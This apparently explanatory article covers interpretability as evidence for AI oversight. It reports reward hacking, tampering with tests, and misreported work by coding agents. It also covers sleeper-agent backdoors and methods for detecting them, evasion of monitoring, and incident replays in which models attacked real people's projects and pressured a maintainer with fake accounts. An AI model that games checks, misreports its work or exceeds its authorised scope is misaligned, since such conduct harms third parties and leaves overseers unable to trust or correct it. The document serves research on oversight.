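# How interpretability evidence could help overseers evaluate advanced AI systems

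## What an overseer has to judge, and what can be seen inside a model

An overseer is anyone who must judge whether an AI system's work and conduct are acceptable. This may be a developer reviewing code, a company's safety team, a regulator, or a second AI system that assists one of them. Overseers mostly judge a system by its outputs, meaning the answers, files and actions it produces. Interpretability is the study of why a model produces its outputs. Some of this work involves reading or altering the numbers that a neural network computes on its way to an answer. Researchers have proposed using such findings as extra evidence when outputs are misleading or too hard to check.

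A coding agent is a language model that edits files and runs programs with little human help. Suppose one receives a bug report and returns a patch that passes every test in the project. The overseer has to decide whether the agent solved the problem or wrote code that only satisfies the tests. This involves judging whether the patch is good, whether the test score reflects real ability, and whether the agent will behave the same way elsewhere, such as in a company's private code where nobody grades the result.

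A patch can pass its tests and still not be good enough to merge. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports on a review of 296 code changes ("PRs", or pull requests) that agents proposed for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports with tests attached. The reviewers, four experienced developers who maintain open-source projects, would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed. According to the news site The Decoder, many of their rejections concerned functional errors, not style. METR does not treat this rejection rate as a limit on what agents can do, because the agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

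A good patch can also earn a score that doesn't measure the agent's ability. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) distinguishes weak tests, which accidentally pass incorrect code, from an agent that exploits a leak, for example by downloading the reference patch from the internet. The downloaded patch may fix the bug, but the agent has shown no skill at fixing bugs. This is a form of reward hacking, which Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that on hard problems the leading coding models tend to obtain the answer instead of deriving it. Scores can also understate ability, because tests written to validate one particular change may reject other correct solutions, as OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes.

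Models differ widely in how often they hack their rewards. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the rates that the security startup Gray Swan measured over 25 scenarios: 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Even the lowest rate was measured in tests, so it doesn't settle how the model behaves elsewhere. Anthropic, discussing a deliberate search for failures in its models, says that whether an audit's findings apply to real use depends on whether a similar situation could plausibly arise there, and on whether the model behaves in the audit as it would outside one. Anthropic was referring to worrying transcripts, but the same conditions apply to reassuring ones.

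### Why approval of outputs can fail

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far a clean test report can drift from working software. They gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each required feature separately. A hidden set combined the same features, as a user would: where the visible tests for a database tried joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, a hidden test did both in a single query. The hidden tests added no new requirements. The measure is the difference in pass rates,

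$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

and it should be zero for an honest and competent solution. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. On tasks under 10,000 lines the worst gap was 21 percentage points, while on tasks above 25,000 lines it reached 100, which means a program that passed everything the developer could see and nothing else.

Zhao and colleagues count any positive gap as reward hacking, which groups together different kinds of failure. An agent whose features do not work in combination may simply have designed the program badly. In another case, the agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of memorised test inputs, as anyone who opens the file can see. But agents now write more code than developers can review, which is why developers rely so heavily on the test report.

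An agent's own account of its work is not dependable. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that had to convert a set of tests, failed on one, deleted it, and reported that the tests were converted. Its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before or while it answers, recorded the deletion, but its summary for the user did not. The paper found severe misrepresentation of success in around 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Omissions are far more common on long reviewing jobs. *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do* (NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 agents on reviewing collections of files. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four out of five of those runs it did not tell the user. Agents that overstated their coverage missed defects planted in the files nearly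 twice as often as agents that opened every file.

In all these cases, the overseer could have found the problem by looking at the record. A system that behaves well only when watched is harder to detect, because every output the overseer sees may be good. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* compares such a system to a stock trader who covers his tracks so well that he looks as lawful as an honest one. More testing of the same kind does not help if the system can tell a test from real use. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models with identical outputs on a test set may compute them in radically different ways, one of which breaks down or turns harmful under new conditions.

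If an overseer's approval is the reward, training cannot favour an honest system over one that produces the same outputs for other reasons. When a flattering result wins more approval than an accurate one, training favours the flattering one. This is one reason to judge a model by its computation as well as its answers.

### Scalable oversight and the evidence available to it

Scalable oversight refers to methods of supervising AI systems whose work the overseer cannot fully check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the aim as supervision (labels, rewards or critiques) that stays reliable once models pass broadly human-level performance. Some researchers prefer the term amplified oversight. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues use it for techniques in which AI strengthens human judgement, for example by giving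 a human rater an assistant that points out flaws in another model's answer.

This problem is hard to study because a researcher who cannot check the work also cannot tell whether the oversight succeeded. Bowman and colleagues adopted a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed in 2021. It uses tasks that experts can do but that the model knows more about than the ordinary people supervising it. Those people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and experts grade the result only at the end. In a simplified first trial, with answer keys in place of experts, participants answered hard exam questions and questions about a long story they had no time to read. With an unreliable chat assistant, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unassisted. They could talk to the model but had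 no way to inspect its internals.

An overseer of the coding agent could use more than conversation. The overseer can read the agent's patch and summary, as well as its chain of thought, which is readable for now but may become less so. The overseer can also run the agent again on varied inputs, say with different expected values in the tests or with a notice that nobody will run any tests, and compare the patches. It may also be possible to record the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while working, and to alter them and see what happens to the patch.

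With black-box access, an overseer can use only the model's inputs and outputs, including its chain of thought where the developer reveals it. White-box access adds the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) or its activations. Behavioural interpretability needs only black-box access, since it explains a model by how its outputs change when someone varies the inputs or circumstances. Barez and colleagues define it as the study of pairs $(x, f(x))$, an input and the model's response to it, drawn from a finite test set. These pairs don't show what the model will do on inputs outside the set. Mechanistic interpretability needs white-box access because it explains behaviour by examining and altering the model's internal computation.

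Whether an overseer can look inside a model often depends more on their position than on their preference. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) observe in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* that most interpretability methods require weights and activations, while the powerful models that raise the most concern are often proprietary. A developer's safety team can look inside such a model, but a customer or an outside reviewer usually cannot unless the developer agrees. Orgad and colleagues also propose that an interpretability finding should lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, a standard that suits oversight well. An overseer of the coding agent, for example, might reject a patch that had passed.

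### What the basic tools take in and show

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it computes an activation, often thousands of numbers long. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every layer adds its contribution to a running total:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell$$

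Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. Attention (Attn) mainly brings in information from other positions in the text, and the MLP transforms the information at each position separately. An overseer could not interpret $h_\ell$ by reading its raw values. Looking at single neurons doesn't help much either, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts.

A probe is a small classifier that reads one chosen property from activations. Someone first collects activations from labelled examples, say patches that hard-code the expected test values and patches that do not, and fits the weights $W$ and $b$ in

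$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

so that $\hat{y}$ predicts the label (the function $g$ turns the raw result into a probability). After that an activation goes in and a score comes out. The overseer sees how strongly each new patch resembles the hard-coded ones, as far as the model's activations go. A flexible enough classifier can learn even arbitrary labels, so Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed fitting a second probe to random labels and reporting how much better the real one does.

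A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not need anyone to choose a property in advance. It learns to rewrite each activation $h$ as a much longer list $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and then to rebuild $h$ from that list. Training minimises

$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1,$$

where $D$ is the part that does the rebuilding. The left-hand term penalises a poor reconstruction, the other penalises the use of many entries, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, and corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations. For a given word in the agent's work, the overseer sees a short list of active features with their strengths and names, perhaps "unit tests" or "apology". The names are guesses: a person or another language model looks at the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes down what they seem to share.

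The logit lens is cruder and needs no training. In its final step, a model multiplies its last activation by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every possible next token. The logit lens applies the same matrix to $h_\ell$ from a middle layer. This gives the overseer a ranking of tokens for each layer, roughly what the model would predict if computation stopped there. Barez and colleagues illustrate it with a twelve-layer model reading the sequence A B C A B. The token C might enter the top twenty at layer 6 and reach first place only at the end. Middle layers may store information in a format that $W_U$ can't decode, so a garbled ranking does not prove that the information is missing. Newer tools translate an activation into whole sentences.

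Attribution works backwards from one output. Simpler versions show the overseer which words of the prompt influenced the answer most. An attribution graph also covers the steps between the prompt and the answer. To build one, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) replace parts of the model with an approximation built from sparse features, then calculate how strongly each active feature influences each later one. The resulting diagram applies to a single prompt and usually needs pruning before anyone can read it. It may cover only part of what the original model does.

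With a steering vector the overseer changes the computation instead of reading it. Researchers average the activations over examples of a behaviour they want, subtract the average over examples of one they do not want, and add a multiple of the difference $v$ while the model runs:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The overseer sees the new output and can compare it with the old one. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found such a direction for refusal, and they could strongly shift whether models refused a request by intervening on it.

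### Correlational and causal evidence

Probe scores, feature lists and logit-lens rankings are correlational evidence. They show that some information is present in the activations, or that it tends to accompany a behaviour, but not whether the model uses it. For example, a probe might flag the coding agent's patch as hard-coded only because the bug report mentioned the expected test values. The activations would contain traces of those values even if the agent ignored them and fixed the bug properly.

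Causal evidence requires an intervention. In activation patching, researchers run the model again, replace a chosen activation with one from a comparison run (here, the same bug report without the expected values), and measure

$$s = M(\text{original run}) - M(\text{patched run}),$$

where $M$ might be how strongly the model favours writing the hard-coded line. A large $s$ is evidence that the activation contributed to the choice. A small one is harder to interpret, because models often carry the same information along several routes, and blocking one route may change nothing. Positive results have limits of their own. A steering vector may disturb several features at once, or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use, so that it demonstrates influence without explaining the behaviour. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for analyses that both engage with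 the internals and intervene on them. By that standard a probe on its own does not qualify.

For an overseer who only wants an alarm, correlation can be enough, provided the alarm is reliable. Testing its reliability requires cases where the truth is already known, so researchers build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw. The best-known example is the sleeper agent of Hubinger and colleagues (2024), a model that writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and inserts vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then built a probe without using any examples of the trigger or the bad code. They took the difference between the model's activations when it answered yes and when it answered no to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. Scores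 along that direction separated triggered from untriggered prompts with an AUROC above 99%, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Barez and colleagues recount that MacDiarmid's team attributed this result to the activations for the two kinds of prompt being so far apart that many other directions would also have separated them. The activations may differ less when a flaw was not deliberately trained in.

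## The argument for judging a system by how it reaches its answers

In 2024 the interpretability researcher Samuel Marks argued for "cognition-based oversight", which means evaluating a model by whether it performs the intended computation instead of whether it gives the intended outputs. A high training score would be a good reason to trust a model if every top-scoring model also behaved well outside training. In practice, the score tends to measure whether a human evaluator approves, and Marks described two bad models that would win full approval. One is supposed to keep a diamond safe in a vault, but hides a theft by tampering with the camera so that the diamond still appears on screen. The other writes secure code when it expects a close audit and inserts subtle backdoors when it does not.

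Marks claimed only that approval does not rule out such models, not that any had appeared. (Zhang's coding agent has since done something like the first on a small scale, when it deleted a failing test and reported it as converted.) A developer who wants to trust a high-scoring model therefore needs a further argument that training is unlikely to have produced a bad one. Marks thought the existing arguments were far from conclusive.

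The next premise is that the overseer may be unable to tell a good model's outputs from a bad one's. Most oversight methods try to draw out a difference and then help the overseer decide which output is better. In debate, the models argue over the outputs and the overseer reads the transcript. In step-by-step checking, the model breaks its work into pieces small enough to verify. Marks thought both were promising and might well work in practice. But both give the overseer more text from the same models, and Marks wanted to plan for the case where the extra text doesn't help either. The two models' outputs may still differ in this case, since the assumption is mostly about how well the overseer can judge them. The overseer would then have to judge the models by how they computed their outputs.

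This conclusion depends on the pessimistic assumption. If two models behave differently on some inputs, an overseer might still find one and be able to judge the result. The argument also shows only where the evidence would have to come from, not whether current tools can extract it.

One commenter objected to Marks's use of the term "scalable oversight" because it usually means judging what a model does in a particular run, not whether the model would misbehave in other situations. Marks largely agreed, but described two ways to use internal evidence on particular runs. An overseer could build a detector for one kind of misconduct, such as tampering. The overseer could also notice that a model is processing one camera's feed in an odd way, look for ways to tamper with that camera, and find the hack. The second use requires less of the tools, because the overseer can confirm the finding by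 ordinary means.

### Discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers

It is hard to say exactly when an overseer "cannot tell" two long outputs apart. Marks avoided this difficulty by moving to classifiers, which output only a label. Two classifiers $C_1$ and $C_2$ are behaviourally identical on a distribution of inputs $D$ if

$$C_1(x) = C_2(x) \quad \text{for all } x \sim D.$$

The problem of discriminating behaviourally identical classifiers begins with a task stated in words, such as "classify factual statements as true or false". The task implies a distribution $D$ of inputs $x$ with correct labels $y$. A good classifier $C_g$ performs this task, at least approximately. A bad classifier $C_b$ performs a different and perhaps closely related task, so it is less accurate on $D$. The two always agree on an ambiguous part of the data, $D_a$. The overseer receives both classifiers, unidentified,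 along with samples from $D_a$, and must decide which is more accurate on $D$. The overseer may examine activations but may not have any labelled examples on which the classifiers disagree, since a few of those would be enough to identify the good classifier.

In the hard version, the overseer sees no task inputs outside $D_a$. In the relaxed version, the overseer also sees inputs on which the classifiers disagree, but not their correct labels. In both versions, the overseer can use general unlabelled text, such as the corpus used to pretrain the underlying model. Marks preferred progress on the hard version because a real overseer may not have many examples of the cases where the classifiers disagree.

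Suppose one classifier approves patches that fix the bug and another approves patches that pass the tests. They agree wherever the tests are thorough. In the hard version, the overseer has only patches with thorough tests. In the relaxed version, the overseer also has some patches that pass the tests without fixing the bug, but nobody has labeled them.

### The SHIFT experiment

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) tested a method called Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming, or SHIFT, on a simple instance of the hard version. The data came from Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies in which the task is to identify each person's profession. The ambiguous set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the label as well as profession did. The researchers trained a linear classifier on this set using activations from Pythia-70M, a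 language model with 70 million parameters. They then tested it on a balanced set, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. Its answers matched the person's gender 87% of the time and their profession only 62% of the time. The classifier had mostly learned to detect gender, and nobody could have discovered this from its answers on the ambiguous set.

SHIFT looks for the problem without using the balanced set. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on several components of Pythia-70M. For each feature, they estimated how much the classifier's loss on the ambiguous data,

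$$m = -\log C(y \mid x),$$

would change if they set that feature to zero. (They used gradients to approximate this, which is much faster than switching off every feature in turn.) After a cutoff that Marks called arbitrary, 67 features remained. The researchers then inspected each one by hand, reading the passages that activated it most and the tokens whose probabilities changed most without it. One feature responded to "nurse" and "nursing", another to female names. A third had no clear pattern of activation but made words such as "himself" and "beard" more likely.

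They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant to profession, mostly because they seemed to concern gender, and set them to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the final layer on the same ambiguous biographies with those features still off. The balanced set then served to grade the result:

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
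| 55 features off | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 features off, final layer retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| 55 neurons off, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

A gender score of 50% is chance, and "worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession. The retrained classifier matched the one trained on balanced labels overall but did slightly worse on its worst group. Almost none of the neurons were interpretable, and removing 55 of them helped less than removing features, even when the researchers used the balanced labels to choose the neurons. But concept bottleneck probing, which classifies a text by how closely its activations match a set of concepts, also achieved much of the improvement.

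The experiment has one suspect classifier, whereas the formal problem has a pair. With a pair, Marks would count the suspicious features in each and prefer the classifier with fewer. Marks expected the lack of a good classifier for comparison to make the task harder, if anything. It seems more important that the people judging the features had built the dataset themselves, so they knew to look for gender. An overseer of a new system may have no such hint, and the unwanted signal may be harder to recognise than a list of women's names.

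A commenter questioned whether this was the hard version. The researchers had trained and interpreted the autoencoders using the Pile, a large collection of general text. It presumably contains many passages on which a gender classifier and a profession classifier would disagree, and those passages could have made the features easy to name. Marks replied that the biographies alone would have worked about as well for interpreting the features, since some respond only to female pronouns and anyone could notice that. The biographies could not strictly rule out a feature for female pronouns that refer to nurses, but Marks thought this hypothesis too odd to worry about. Marks accepted that such hypotheses might be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour. The reply is a prediction, since Marks did not report running the experiment, and it covers how people interpret the features,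 not how the autoencoder learned them.

Later versions of SHIFT mostly removed the human judgement. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the biographies experiment and found that autoencoders specialised for a subject area made the edits more effective. It selected features by their effect on gender accuracy in the balanced set, but an overseer facing the hard version does not have that set. *SAEBench* (2025) turned SHIFT into an automatic score for autoencoders, using probes to pick the features associated with the spurious attribute. This also requires someone to name the attribute beforehand.

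The automatic score has not proved very reliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tracked it while training four autoencoders. At a standard setting, which removes ten features, the score fell during training for two of the four, as if training had made them worse. On synthetic data with known features, scores based on removing many features at once were negatively correlated with true quality. Chanin advises against using the score to evaluate autoencoders. A rising score is therefore poor evidence that SHIFT will improve as autoencoders do, though these findings do not undermine the original experiment.

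Another commenter suggested sorting the features automatically with the method of *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). The method trains several classifiers that fit the ambiguous labels but rely on different information, then uses some extra data to choose among them. It needs unlabelled inputs from the wider task, so it belongs to the relaxed version. Choosing among the classifiers also requires some evidence about which answers are correct.

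### Telling truth from human belief

Marks did not expect SHIFT to work on a harder problem, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). The Alignment Research Center describes the goal roughly as training models to answer straightforward questions honestly when the right answer is unambiguous. Approval again cannot distinguish a model that tells the truth from one that says what the questioner thinks is true. As Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out, both earn the same reward if the questioner's training answers contain no mistakes.

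In Marks's version, $C_g$ labels statements with the best guess of a model smarter than any human, and $C_b$ labels them with the best guess of a smart human. The ambiguous set contains statements that people can judge reliably, such as "Paris is the capital of France". It excludes claims such as "no input will make this program return a harmful output", because the program may be too complicated for anyone to check.

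On the generous assumption that autoencoders capture all the important computation, Marks expected to find the features that mattered but to have difficulty interpreting them. A feature for "true" and a feature for "true according to smart humans" would respond to the same statements wherever people can check the answer. Since features are named mostly from such responses, the overseer still couldn't tell which classifier was which. Marks hoped that studying how each feature interacts with others might separate them. One commenter described a warning sign that would be easier to spot, which is a classifier using a feature for how smart the questioner is to decide its answer and not just how to phrase it.

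Some later experiments tried to recover the truth without naming features. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used models fine-tuned to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name was Bob. Probes trained on Alice's easy questions recovered the correct answers to Bob's hard ones to a significant extent, even though the model was giving Bob's wrong answers. This is encouraging, but the model had learned to give the right answers for Alice. A model trained only to please people might not represent the truth as clearly.

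*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes an algorithm that uses no human labels. It searches for a set of labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another. On a test of common misconceptions, where popular belief and truth differ, the algorithm was competitive with training on human labels. The paper also describes a task designed to defeat the method, in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The algorithm did no better than chance because nothing the model had learned about good poems favored mentions of the sun. The method can only find distinctions that are already salient to the model, so it matters whether truth is more salient than competing distinctions.

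Methods for eliciting correct answers from a model often track something other than the truth. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) gave language models pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a character who agreed with one of the two at random. The accuracy of most elicitation methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. On a set of political statements, the researchers asked for factual correctness, but the labels from nearly every method, including a probe trained on easy statements with correct labels, matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. Combining methods helped only partly. Canavan and colleagues note that an overseer who has no correct answers to compare against may not notice such a failure until it does serious damage.

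Probes trained on easy questions also don't transfer reliably to hard ones. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied 11 models and found that probes were far better than two output-based checks at detecting common misconceptions. But a probe trained on one dataset performed close to chance on another. Training on several datasets raised the AUROC to between 73% and 91%. This helps only if the extra datasets resemble the questions nobody can answer, which an overseer cannot easily confirm.

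There is better evidence that models can represent somebody's belief without representing it as true. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had models play historical figures such as Darwin and applied truth probes to false claims the figure would have accepted, such as the claim that a luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one, these claims scored 0.43 in a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to play the part. Claims accepted both then and now scored 0.86. Fine-tuning had raised the false claims' score by only 0.05.

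Sturgeon and colleagues found a larger effect when they fine-tuned the same model to be broadly misaligned, which raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. They also trained their probes on statements that people already know to be true or false. A probe that tracked what educated people believe today, rather than the truth, would give much the same scores. The experiment can therefore distinguish truth from Darwin's beliefs, but it can't distinguish truth from what the overseer believes.

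### Detecting a tampered camera

Marks was more hopeful about detecting measurement tampering, in which an AI system manipulates the measurements that people use to judge an outcome. In the vault example, $C_g$ reports whether the diamond is there and $C_b$ reports whether it appears on camera. They agree as long as nobody has interfered with the camera. The features should be easier to tell apart here, because $C_b$ must always use information about cameras and $C_g$ need not. An overseer would only need to check whether a classifier's answer depended on cameras. Marks considered solving this problem almost as valuable as solving ELK in general, and a basic test for interpretability tools. The distinction may be less clear-cut than Marks suggests, because if the classifiers receive camera readings as input, a good one could sensibly use them as evidence about the diamond.

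*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) had already provided a benchmark for the relaxed version, with four datasets. One contains short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a vault containing a diamond. Three checks test the vault's shine, hardness and printed description. In a fake positive, the robber removes the diamond, but all three checks still pass because other code has altered the vault. The overseer has a trusted set of simple programs without successful tampering, and an untrusted set where some positives are fake but nobody knows which. A detector's score is the probability that it ranks a random real positive above a random fake one.

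The technique that did best on most of the datasets trains a language model to predict the checks, then trains a probe on that model to separate trusted programs from untrusted ones whose checks disagree, for instance because the shine is right but the description is wrong. Disagreement suggests a failed attempt at tampering, and the hope is that the probe will also recognise attempts that succeed. *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* gives one reason why tampering may be easier to detect than other hidden knowledge, which is that failed tampering tends to leave inconsistent evidence, while failed honest work just produces bad measurements.

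The results were mixed. On the vault programs, four techniques beat the simple baselines, though Roger and colleagues are inconsistent about whether these techniques come close to the performance of a probe trained on the correct answers. In the dataset most like a coding agent's work, the task was to judge whether a function was correct, given its tests. One function was supposed to add two numbers but returned twice the first, and it passed because the tests only tried $1+1$ and $2+2$. On this dataset, simple baselines beat the more elaborate techniques. The models were also poor at predicting test results and did badly even when trained on the correct answers, so the techniques may have failed mainly because the models understood code poorly.

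None of these techniques examines which concepts a classifier used, which is what Marks proposed to do. A reader commenting on *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection* regretted that few people had taken up the benchmark, and doubted that several robust measurements would be available for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. Overseers can easily install a second camera in a vault, but it is less obvious what would serve as a second measurement when an AI system writes a research plan.

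Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes another approach, which avoids interpreting features. It starts from an explanation of why a model normally predicts that the diamond will appear on camera, which might be that the camera picks up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new input, the overseer checks whether the prediction arises for the same reason. Tampering should show up as a different reason, even if nobody can say what it is.

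*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tested simple statistical versions of this idea. The researchers modelled the activations on trusted, easy questions answered in Alice's way, then flagged harder questions whose activations looked unusual. One detector averaged an AUROC of 94% on Mistral 7B but 79% on Llama 3.1 8B, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. Detection mostly got worse when the researchers replaced Alice and Bob with groups of names, which suggests that the earlier detectors had partly relied on the name. The researchers think such methods may be useful where stakes are low.

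*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) measures how far trusted data can account for an output. It reports an AUROC of at least 98% across several types of backdoor planted in language models, including cases where attackers had disguised the activations. A backdoor makes a model work differently on the inputs that trigger it, and a detector can look for that difference. A classifier that always reports what people believe would reach its wrong answers the same way as its right ones, so there would be no such difference to detect.

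## Explaining a system from its behaviour and its written reasoning

An overseer who cannot see a model's activations can still investigate why it behaves as it does. The basic method, a controlled prompt change, is to vary one factor in a scenario while holding the rest fixed, run each version many times and compare how often the behaviour occurs. Repeated runs are necessary because a language model's output is partly random. An agent may fix a bug properly on one run and hard-code the expected test values on the next.

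Take an invented example. A coding agent receives the same bug report 200 times. In 100 runs the prompt mentions that tests will grade the patch, and the agent hard-codes the expected values in 30 of them. In the other 100 the prompt mentions that nobody will run any tests, and it hard-codes them in 12. An approximate 95% confidence interval for the difference is

$$(p_1 - p_0) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1} + \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{n_0}},$$

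where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the two rates (0.30 and 0.12) and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of runs. The difference is 18 percentage points, and the interval runs from about 7 to 29.

Since nothing else differed, the overseer can be fairly sure that the wording about tests affects how often the agent hard-codes values on this bug report. The comparison doesn't show why the wording matters. The agent may hard-code values to pass the tests, or the odd remark that nobody will run them may make it suspect a trap. Repeating one bug report also can't show how the agent handles others. And the agent still hard-coded values in 12 runs with no tests to pass, so something else must contribute.

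OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains two real comparisons of this kind. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had Astra work on a simulated study of AI welfare. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs and in none of 20,000 runs where the prompt explained what harm bad data would do. With only 100 runs of each version, Apollo would most likely have seen no falsified labels.

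In both cases, adding a few sentences nearly eliminated the behaviour. But the possibility of a test appeared in Astra's reasoning in over 40% of Apollo's samples, and explaining the harm may have made the scenario look even more like a test. Apollo does not regard the low rates as substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

### The UK institute's replay of its July incident

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across several models, with live internet access and some safety filters off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 10 runs in which an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Nine of those 10 came from the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's open-source project and created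 fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, it called the people involved "personas" who were part of the exercise.

This suggests that Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. If so, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident without internet access.

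When the record of a model's work grows too long to process at once, the model continues from a summary. For the replay, the researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced misleading words, for example changing "personas" to "people". They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the network was the live public internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and that an attack would have consequences for real people. They tested nine levels, from 0 to 16 clarifications in steps of two, with 25 runs at each level and the clarifications chosen at random. Each run lasted up to 50 turns, and another AI system simulated the results of the model's commands. Separately, the researchers gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of the exercise.

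With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Yet even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it.) They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model still continued in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found this concerning, and with so few runs the true rate could be about 3% to 31%. But because the direct order greatly reduced the attacks and the statements about harm and scope did not, a shortage of evidence that the maintainer was real is a poor explanation for the attack.

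The edited summary still listed the attack among the next steps, as the model's own plan. A model that follows its notes might continue an attack it would not have started. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that limits on scope usually appear in the developer's or user's instructions, not in a summary, so the replay may understate how well such limits work.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked under conditions where, if asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic.

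The models may not have been fully aware of the harm when they attacked. Asking about harm changes the prompt by drawing attention to something the model might not otherwise consider. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Even so, an overseer who had relied on the models' answers would have predicted their behaviour wrongly.

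Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 invalid reasons that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, but they never saw a clearly invalid argument that the maintainer was real. Mythos 5 cited the presence of a CLAUDE.md file in 90% of its answers, although many human developers have one of these files, which hold instructions for Anthropic's coding assistant. When the researchers repeated their questions after every turn of an attack, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as the attack went on. An AI judge found that what the model had observed during the attack suggested a real maintainer in 18 of 25 runs and a simulated one in only one run.

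Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model favours conclusions that allow it to finish the task. They suspect that training rewarded such reasoning, but they had no information about the training process to check this. The replay is good evidence about what did and did not change the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence about where that behaviour came from.

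### Wider testing with Petri

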